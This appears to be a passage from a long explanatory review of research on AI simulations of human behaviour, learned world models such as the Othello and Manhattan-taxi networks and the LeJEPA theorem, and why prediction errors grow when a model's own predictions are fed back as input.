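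Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving as they would. Suppose a person plays slot machine A 55 times, notices that machine B now pays better, and plays B 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a program following this rule would never switch to B. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Centaur played a similar game by itself, it never switched in some runs.

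Binz and colleagues had also run such a test, on a game in which players decide when to try an unfamiliar option. Centaur scored about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8). But Namazova and colleagues found that in the same game people explore more when they have more turns left, and that Centaur did not reproduce this despite its similar score.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four experiments with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the psychologists' models, though less well than with the real instructions. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the task.

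*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues, more charitably, that Centaur is completing a story about someone in an experiment rather than taking part in one itself. If that person plainly doesn't always press J, a sensible reader would disregard the instruction too. Even so, the result gives researchers reason to be cautious about using Centaur to find out how new instructions would change people's behaviour.

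Another criticism, made in *Not Even Wrong* (2025), is that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. That matters for explaining the mind, but a stand-in only has to behave as people do. A more relevant problem is that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times, as *Science* (2025) reported.

### Simulated users of software

Developers already widely use simulated users to test chat assistants in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played the same airline or shop customers, in 165 tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

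The simulated customers made the assistant's job easier by volunteering details, staying polite and rarely complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a small trial, the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to describe how people behave. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

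The choice of model also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the assistant's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. When they used simulated customers to predict the assistant's success with real Americans, the predictions were off by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some of this error is chance, because the researchers graded each task's difficulty from only five simulated attempts, but that applies to both groups.

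Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether simulated users would at least rank assistants in the same order as real users. They used six simulators and nine assistants to replay 351 real sessions in which people had made things such as apps and designs. Of the 36 possible pairs of assistants, the simulator that did best at ranking put about 30 in the same order as real users had. The simulator with the best combined score for realism and ranking got only about 26 right.

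Some of the simulated users were too easily satisfied. One that wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel replied "perfect" both to an assistant that had made the two images and to one that had only written prompts to paste into an image generator. Others knew too much. A real user complained that a program was "just like not updating", but the simulated version of that user named the programming mistake and supplied the fix.

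Website designers often run a simpler test, showing people a picture of a page and asking where they would click first to complete a task. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 3,431 people in 12 such studies that organisations had run on their own designs. The model's most popular click matched people's in 71% of tasks, but the overall distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53%. On average, people's clicks on a task covered nine different parts of the page, while the model's covered about five.

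The model missed many of the clicks that came from misunderstanding a label, and designers run the test largely to find such mistakes. GOMS also left out such mistakes, but its creators meant it for skilled users. Neither detailed personas nor a newer model, GPT-5.2, meaningfully improved the results. Kuric and colleagues work for UXtweak, which runs a platform for research with real participants, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But other researchers also found too little variety in simulated answers.

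### What simulated people are good for

Simulations are more reliable for comparing options than for measuring their effects. In five published experiments, Park's simulations overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, but the correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92. Five experiments are few, but they suggest that a researcher could use simulations to choose which idea to test on people first. Simulations would be a poor guide to how many people to recruit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A study planned around an effect overstated by a factor of 4.9 would have about one twenty-fourth of the participants it needed.

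*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a similar strength. Its system correctly predicted which of two groups would score higher on a survey question 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) used Centaur to search for theories of how people choose between two products. A program invented theories, designed experiments to tell them apart, and revised the theory that did worse, using only Centaur's simulated choices. The researchers then tested the resulting theories against ten experiments with real people. The best theory had a squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for the better of the two textbook rules the search started from. Theories found with real participants reached 0.018.

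A simulator used to choose between two theories only needs to be accurate where their predictions differ. The products task was also close to Centaur's training data. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when the experiments become less similar to that data or the theories' predictions become more alike.

Simulating 10,000 people removes most of the random error but none of the bias. The average answer from Peng's twins typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues compare this gap to the error from asking only ten real people, and adding more twins would not shrink the gap.

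Some successes may also come from answers the model has already read. Peng's twins showed the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is preselected, in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. Twins can also get well-known effects wrong. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), an earlier study of twins built from the same data, found that they reproduced most known effects but reversed the sunk-cost fallacy, people's tendency to persist with something because they have already paid for it. A company can't count on similar success with a new product, because nobody has published how people will respond to it.

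People also react to being predicted, as the hospital staff might when they learn that the robot always waits. If a shop uses simulated customers to time its discounts, real customers may learn to wait for the discounts, and the shop can't tell from earlier records how many will. The twins exaggerated even a familiar reaction of this kind. They were more likely than their human counterparts to choose what to watch to influence later recommendations.

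### Which old difficulties have eased

Building a user model no longer takes years of specialist work. Grundy needed hand-written stereotypes and BUGGY needed a catalogue of errors, but a language model can work from an interview in ordinary English. It can also answer questions nobody planned for. In Park's study, a conventional statistical program matched 72.6% of people's answers, almost the same as the best prompted simulation, but unlike the language model, it first had to be trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

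It is still hard to work out what sets one person apart from others like them. Like Grundy, Peng's twins relied heavily on stereotypes. Their answers were closer to those of simulations that had only demographic facts (a difference of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.25). Better evidence can help. Park's simulations that used both interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic stereotype.

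Developers still need people to check the simulations. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one assistant. Each of four existing sets of automatic checks caught at most six of the faults, and none caught the favouritism. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers compare many assistants in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

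## Do models learned from data capture the world or only shortcuts?

Centaur could predict people's choices without the real instructions because their earlier choices were a good clue to their later ones. Relying on such a clue is a shortcut, which gives the right answer only while circumstances match the training data. A model that has captured how its subject works should still be right when circumstances change. The difference matters because nearly everyone who builds world models now relies on learning from data.

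### The case for learning

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for learning in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that progress then levels off and general methods that can use more computing power overtake those programs. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, while programs built on human understanding of chess fell behind. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods a program needs to discover those contents.

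Cyc's history fits this argument, but two of Sutton's main examples, chess and Go, provide little evidence about learned world models. Those programs searched ahead using the exact rules of the game, which are a perfect hand-written transition rule. Sutton's argument is also about performance, and a program can perform well without representing how its subject works.

### How researchers look for a learned model

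Suppose a neural network has learned from recordings to steer the hospital robot, and an engineer wants to know whether it keeps track of the door. The engineer can use a *probe*, a small separate program trained to tell from the network's internal numbers whether the door was open. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the network contains that information, but it may not use it. A powerful probe may also work out part of the answer itself, so researchers repeat the test on an untrained network for comparison.

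An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The engineer changes the internal numbers so that the probe reads "closed" when the door is open. If the robot then stops, its behaviour depends on that part of the network.

The engineer can also keep the network the same and change its surroundings, for example by moving or painting the door. This test is closest to what a user cares about, but a failure doesn't show what went wrong. The network may have no useful model of the corridor, or it may have a good one and misread the painted door.

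### Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, with no board or rules. The move the network ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorization could not explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games outside its training data.

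A probe could tell from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white with 98% accuracy, compared with 74% on an untrained network. A simpler probe, which takes a weighted sum of the internal numbers, did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, since it predicts moves for both players in turn. With those labels, the simpler probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A probe may therefore fail because the network lacks the information or because the researchers looked for it in the wrong form.

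Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers to flip one disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, so the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

The network also seems to use shortcuts. In the second half of the game, it often identified the legal moves before its calculation had produced a fully correct internal board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Changing the internal board late in the game still altered the network's moves, so the shortcuts had not replaced the board.

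The finding also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board's layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

An Othello player can make legal moves without knowing the whole board, and a driver can make legal turns without knowing the whole city. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each journey in the training data consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random drives.

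The first network seemed to have learned the city's layout. For pairs of places that had not appeared together in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a route to the destination.

| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random drives |
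|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

In the second row, 1% is the chance of a detour at each turn. No street was closed, though news reports often describe the result as the effect of closing 1% of the streets. The average training route had about 40 turns, and about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33). Since about a third of the routes failed, a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

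Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the first network had no examples of how to recover from one. The random drives went everywhere, in every direction. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

Even the network trained on random drives failed another test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward journeys are possible after both. The network often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other, scoring 0.50 out of 1. Vafa and colleagues used the network's directions to draw the map they implied, which included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They concluded that the networks were far from recovering the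 real street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the network trained on random drives and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal numbers whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the network then chose the right final turn in more than half of the trials. A probe given an intersection and a turn identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

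Some of the network's failures happened because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of numbers, and the pattern for the taxi's true position weakens when the drive has already been long and the destination is still far away. The pattern for another intersection can then take over, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the tangled map. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every turn, success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

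This reply doesn't hold for the network trained on shortest routes, whose performance famously collapsed after a few detours. It did have a poor map. In that network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position for only 13% of intersections, and their probe found the right next intersection only 24% of the time.

More layers and better training can improve the map further. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers. It also describes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, this method raised the share of correct next intersections from 82% to 95%.

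### Planets and forces

Astronomers predicted the planets' movements accurately before they understood them. Kepler found in the early 17th century that the planets follow ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, the same force that makes objects fall and causes tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained on orbits would also go from predicting them to learning the force behind them.

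Researchers trained a neural network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed little help, but this one's predictions were badly wrong. The researchers then used a program to search for formulas that fit the predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

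In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The network therefore had to learn from scratch that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Because it represented distance poorly, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training data so that the network learned to handle its own small errors.

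Their network then learned Kepler's version. When it could see the last 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from it almost perfectly, but the force less well. When the researchers let it see only the last two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because of this approximate rule for short time steps:

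next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the sun's pull provides the acceleration. With only two noisy points, the network can't fit an ellipse well, so it has to compute the pull.

The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions than the one that had learned forces. So Kepler's model is better for someone who only wants to know where the planet will be. It would fail if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse, because it has no way to represent a new force.

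The study also qualifies Sutton's argument. Nobody wrote Newton's law into the network, but the researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for. Their evidence comes from probes, so it shows that the network encodes the force but not that it would apply the force to a new task, which is what Vafa's team had tested.

### What the LeJEPA theorem proves

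Researchers can check an orbit model for forces because they already know that forces shape orbits. But nobody has a complete list of the latent variables behind a video of a kitchen, which are the hidden quantities, such as positions and masses, that produce the picture. A guarantee that a training method will find these variables would help. This property, called *identifiability*, is hard to obtain because many different sets of hidden quantities can produce the same observations.

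In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (May 2026) proved that LeJEPA has this property under certain conditions. LeJEPA, a version of LeCun's JEPA design, trains a network to turn each observation into a list of numbers under two constraints. Related observations, such as neighbouring frames of a video, should get similar numbers. Over the whole dataset, the numbers should follow a *Gaussian* distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. Without the second constraint, the network could satisfy the first by giving every observation the same numbers.

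The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another, and that their overall distribution doesn't change over time. Each variable must change by a predictable part plus random noise. For the main result, the variables must also be Gaussian, and each must follow the rule

new value = ρ × old value + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely one frame resembles the next. If the network meets both demands perfectly, its numbers are then the true latent variables, except that they may be rotated or reflected.

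The proof works because distortions make neighbouring frames less alike. If a latent variable's correlation from one frame to the next (ρ) is 0.9, the part of a representation that depends on the variable's square has a correlation of only 0.81 (0.9²), and the part that depends on its cube has 0.73 (0.9³). A representation that takes 20% of its variation from the squared part and the rest from the variable itself has an overall correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. An undistorted one reaches 0.9, so training favours it.

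A rotation mixes the variables but keeps the distances between states. For example, the network might represent the sum and difference of a cup's position and a lamp's brightness instead of representing each separately. Klindt and colleagues also proved that a planner that looks for the shortest path to a goal will choose the same actions either way.

Their second theorem says that the Gaussian is the only distribution with this guarantee. LeJEPA can still learn a world model under other distributions, though some people have taken the theorem to mean it can't. In any world that meets the general assumptions, the feature that is easiest to predict from one frame to the next always rises as the latent variable rises, but the relationship is certain to be a straight line only in a Gaussian world. In other worlds, the network might stretch the middle of the cup's shelf and squeeze the ends,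 but it would keep the positions in order. A planner could then misjudge how far the cup has to move without confusing left and right.

Real training never meets the two demands perfectly, so Klindt and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If δ measures how far the network falls short on similarity and ε how far its numbers are from having equal, uncorrelated spreads, the average squared error is at most

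D + (ε + D)², where D = δ ÷ (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.01, D is 0.05 and the error is at most about 0.054, which is small for variables with a variance of 1. If neighbouring frames are nearly identical, with ρ = 0.99, D rises to 0.45 and the limit on the error becomes almost useless. This version covers imperfect training in a Gaussian world, but it gives no guarantee for a non-Gaussian world or for something like the hospital door, which is either open or closed and doesn't meet the general assumptions.

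The researchers tested the theory on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles at random from a Gaussian distribution, LeJEPA recovered them with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When a trained program steered the arm towards goals, the score never exceeded 0.5. The steered arm violated several of the theory's assumptions at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. As with the taxis, random movement was better training data than purposeful movement. This is a problem for developers, because most recordings of cars, factories and people show purposeful movement.

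The theorem also leaves out actions. It covers how a network represents the state, but the network still has to learn what each action does to that state.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) showed in *DSReg* how to undo the rotation. Their example is a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one of the robot's internal numbers mixes the two positions, changing that number moves both. Their method looks for the rotation in which each number affects as few parts of the observation as possible. Suppose the cup's position affects 10 pixels and a lamp's brightness affects 100, including those 10. If each number represents only one of these variables, the two numbers have 110 effects on pixels in total. If both numbers are mixtures, each affects all 100 pixels, for a total of 200, so the method chooses the unmixed version.

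This method works if no two variables affect exactly the same parts of the observation and their effects don't cancel out. For example, it could not separate two lamps that light exactly the same pixels. It also has to start from a representation that is correct apart from a rotation, so in practice LeJEPA's assumptions must hold too.

### Changing the colours

A robot's colour makes no difference to how it pushes a block. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tests whether learned models still work when such details change. In its Push-T task, a program uses a learned model to plan how to move a small disc so that it pushes a T-shaped block into position. The table shows how often three models succeeded after the researchers changed one feature of the scene. LeWM is trained in a similar way to LeJEPA, PLDM is another JEPA model, and DINO-WM uses a network already trained on a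 large collection of ordinary images.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the disc | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the disc | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the disc | 26% | 52% | 18% |

LeWM had succeeded 94% of the time on tasks like those in its training data, so even the unchanged version here was harder for it. The team includes LeCun and several of LeWM's developers, who had no reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

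The training data for these models had only one set of colours, so nothing in it showed that colour could be ignored. The test doesn't show which part of a model failed. LeWM might still predict correctly how a block moves when pushed but fail to locate a disc of the wrong colour, much as the taxi network trained on random drives had a good map but lost track of its position. Maes and colleagues also found that LeWM's prediction errors poorly predicted whether its plans succeeded, so developers can't take low errors as a sign that the model is ready for use.

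Other models do better. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested planners that use V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos. It reports that on a robot task left out of the planners' training, they kept about nine-tenths of their usual success rate, while a planner based on a rival network, VideoPrism, completed 5 of 40 attempts. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that generally outperforms LeWM when images contain visual noise.

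Good results on such tests can also mislead. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), two models kept nearly their normal success rate on a task with a cube after changes to the scene. But a program acting at random succeeded 48% of the time on that task, so the models could have lost much of their skill without their scores falling far.

### Physics in generated video

Video generators learn from far more varied scenes than Push-T, and their output looks realistic. But it is hard to check whether a generated ball falls at the right speed, because its size and its distance from the camera are unknown. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) solved this by putting two objects in each scene. For example, two blocks of different mass sliding down identical ramps should reach the bottom at the same time, whatever the scale of the picture. They used about 500 such scenes, covering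 eight kinds of motion, and gave each generator a description and the first frame.

For most kinds of motion, the score compares two quantities, a and b, that should be equal:

score = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (|a| + |b|)

Blocks that take one second and three seconds to arrive would score 0.5. None of the six generators, which included Google's Veo 3.1, averaged more than 0.42, although all six scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Larger versions did no better than smaller ones. The researchers had already discarded videos in which the basic motion was wrong, such as a dropped object that didn't fall. *PhyGround* (2026), which used human judges to assess eight video models, also found that the models' videos often violated basic physics.

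These results are strong evidence against using current generators wherever timing or force matters. The generators may still have learned some physics, since a network could represent the right motion but render it badly, and neither study examined the networks' internal representations. Some of the errors would also be harmless in use. A robot that only needs to predict that a released cup will fall can plan with a generator that gets the speed wrong.

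### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

All these models had finished learning before researchers tested them. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures whether an AI agent can learn during the test. It puts the agent in a small game-like environment without instructions, where it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading AI models scored under 1%.

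The leading models' scores had risen steeply by November. Memorised shortcuts help little on such a test, because the agent has to find out what its actions do in an unfamiliar environment.

During the test, the agent can guess at a rule, try it, and drop it if the result is wrong. The taxi networks could not learn this way. The one trained on shortest routes had the same poor map after a forced detour as before it, no matter how many errors it made.

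The test measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show what form the agent's model of a game takes. Richens's theorem suggests that an agent able to reach many goals that each take many steps must have information about how its environment works, but solving a game requires reaching only one goal. The games are also much simpler environments than a kitchen or a road. People designed them to be solvable, and the agent can experiment freely because a wrong guess usually wastes only a few moves. A robot working in a hospital can't learn how a full glass behaves by repeatedly dropping one.

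## Why do errors grow when a model is run forward?

A robot can practise handling glasses in a learned model of a kitchen, where it won't break real ones. To do this, it runs the model forward, using each prediction as the input to the next. Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets all of 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance, it could make only about one mistake in every 1,000 steps.

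The figure of 37% depends on errors being independent. A model that is always right about 99 hospital corridors and always wrong about one is also 99% accurate on average, but if each rollout stays in a single corridor, 99% of its 100-step rollouts will be right. The figure also depends on counting a rollout as wrong after a single mistake, whereas many mistakes fade and others grow.

### How fast errors grow

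For a quantity such as position, the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a standard limit. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and L the largest factor by which one step of the real system can multiply the gap between two states. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε, so after k steps the error is at most

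ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

The table shows this limit for a model that is off by at most 1 centimetre per step.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m | 1.4 km |

A marble in a bowl behaves like the first row, because it settles in the same place wherever it starts. A pencil balanced on its tip behaves like the last row until it lands. In a real room, the error stops growing once it is as large as the room.

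### The simulation lemma

A planner wants to know how much reward a way of acting will bring. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong a model can be about that. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its standard form:

|V − V̂| ≤ εᵣ ÷ (1 − γ) + γεₜ ÷ (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the actual total reward from a fixed way of acting, and V̂ is the total the model predicts. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. These weights add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

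εᵣ is the largest error in the model's predicted reward for one step, and εₜ is the largest total difference between its probabilities for the next state and the true ones. Suppose a door stays open with probability 0.8 and closes with probability 0.2, but the model predicts 0.81 and 0.19. The two differences of 0.01 add up to an εₜ of 0.02. The model has assigned half of that, 1% of the probability, to the wrong outcome.

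The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon because the model can misplace some probability at every step within that horizon, and each misplacement can affect all the reward that follows. An error in the predicted reward affects only its own step, so the first term grows in proportion to the horizon.

Here are the limits for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

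| Effective horizon | Largest possible total reward | Standard bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the standard bound allows an error ten times as large as the largest possible reward, so it is useless. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% at every step, even after it has misplaced everything. They calculated instead how much of the predicted and true probabilities must still overlap. After t steps that is at least 0.99ᵗ, which gives 37% after 100 steps, as before. The resulting bound is

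1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − εᵣ) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − εₜ ÷ 2))

They also proved that no smaller bound is possible, by constructing a case that reaches it. Suppose a robot earns one point per step until it gets stuck. It never gets stuck, but its model predicts a 1% chance per step of getting stuck for good. With an effective horizon of 100, the robot earns 100 points, while the model predicts about 50.

Most real systems do better because few mistakes are permanent. If somebody has a 10% chance of freeing a stuck robot at each step, and the model includes this, the error falls from 50 points to about 8. Errors also matter less if they concern things that don't affect the reward, or if they affect two options equally, as they did when Project Ernestine compared two workstations.

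### Chaos

Even a perfect transition rule can't predict a *chaotic* system far ahead, because tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a weather forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.1 degrees, and errors double every two days. After ten days the error is 3.2 degrees. With instruments ten times as precise, the error starts at 0.01 degrees and takes about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days, to reach 0.1. The forecast therefore extends 6.6 days further, and another tenfold improvement would add only 6.6 more. If errors grew in proportion to time instead, the same tenfold improvement would let forecasters predict ten times as far ahead.

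More training can't remove the limit that measurement error puts on prediction, because the error doesn't come from the model. The limit applies to particular events, but averages can remain predictable. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on a given day next summer can still predict that July will be warmer than January.

Robots face a related difficulty when objects touch. A difference of a millimetre can determine whether a cup at the edge of a table stays or falls. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such abrupt changes among the reasons long rollouts are unreliable in tasks with a lot of contact.

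### How planners exploit a model's mistakes

When a planner searches for the best way of acting instead of following a fixed one, it tends to favor plans that the model overrates. Suppose it compares 50 familiar plans, each really worth 10 points, with 50 unfamiliar ones, each really worth 8. The model's estimates are typically off by half a point for the familiar plans and by three points for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest estimate will be about 11 points among the familiar plans and nearly 15 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan and get 8 points. Searching through more plans makes this worse, because some estimates will be even further off.

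In *World Models*, the best-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to play a version of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge monsters' fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. A second network learned from 10,000 rounds of random play to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then practised entirely inside the second network's predictions, which Ha and Schmidhuber called a dream.

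In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the dream's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the second network's internal numbers. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They made the dream harder to exploit by adding randomness, which they controlled with a setting called temperature.

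| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the dream's monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it could not learn to dodge. At the highest, the dream was so erratic that the controller learned less. A developer who looked only at scores in the dream would have chosen the worst controller. The researchers found the best temperature by testing the controllers in the real game, which is easy with Doom but would not be with a hospital robot.

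### Training for prediction, using for control

Developers usually train a model to predict as accurately as possible on average, but a planner needs accuracy where it affects decisions. Researchers call this *objective mismatch*. For example, the video model got nearly every pixel of the hospital corridor right but always showed the door open. Other errors hardly matter. Ha and Schmidhuber's model often got the number of monsters wrong, but the controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 still played well.

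The average error also depends on whose actions produced the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the simulation lemma that measures a model's error on its training data and needs an extra term for how far the agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour in that data. A planner must depart from the recorded behaviour to improve on it, which increases this term.

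One response is to train the model to predict the value of each situation accurately, rather than every detail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a value-aware loss. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) took a similar approach to chess and Go. Its learned model predicted rewards, good moves and who was likely to win, without having to reproduce the board. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that progress has to come from changing the training objective, because mathematicians can't tighten the simulation lemma much further. However, a model trained around one goal, such as winning at chess, may lack what a different goal requires, such as losing as quickly as possible.

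### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. The program starts from a recorded state, runs the model for a few steps and adds a learned estimate of all later reward. This estimate is often too high, because the program favours actions whose value it has overestimated, and shorter rollouts depend on it more. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps and 13% after 200.

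In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) used long rollouts, usually of 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, their program did about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated future rewards. Using short rollouts is therefore a trade-off rather than a general rule.

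Ni and colleagues used an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same data, to decide where to stop each rollout. The models' predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and different for rare ones, so differences between them are a sign that a prediction may be wrong. An ensemble takes more computing than a single model, and its models can all make the same mistake because they learned from the same data.

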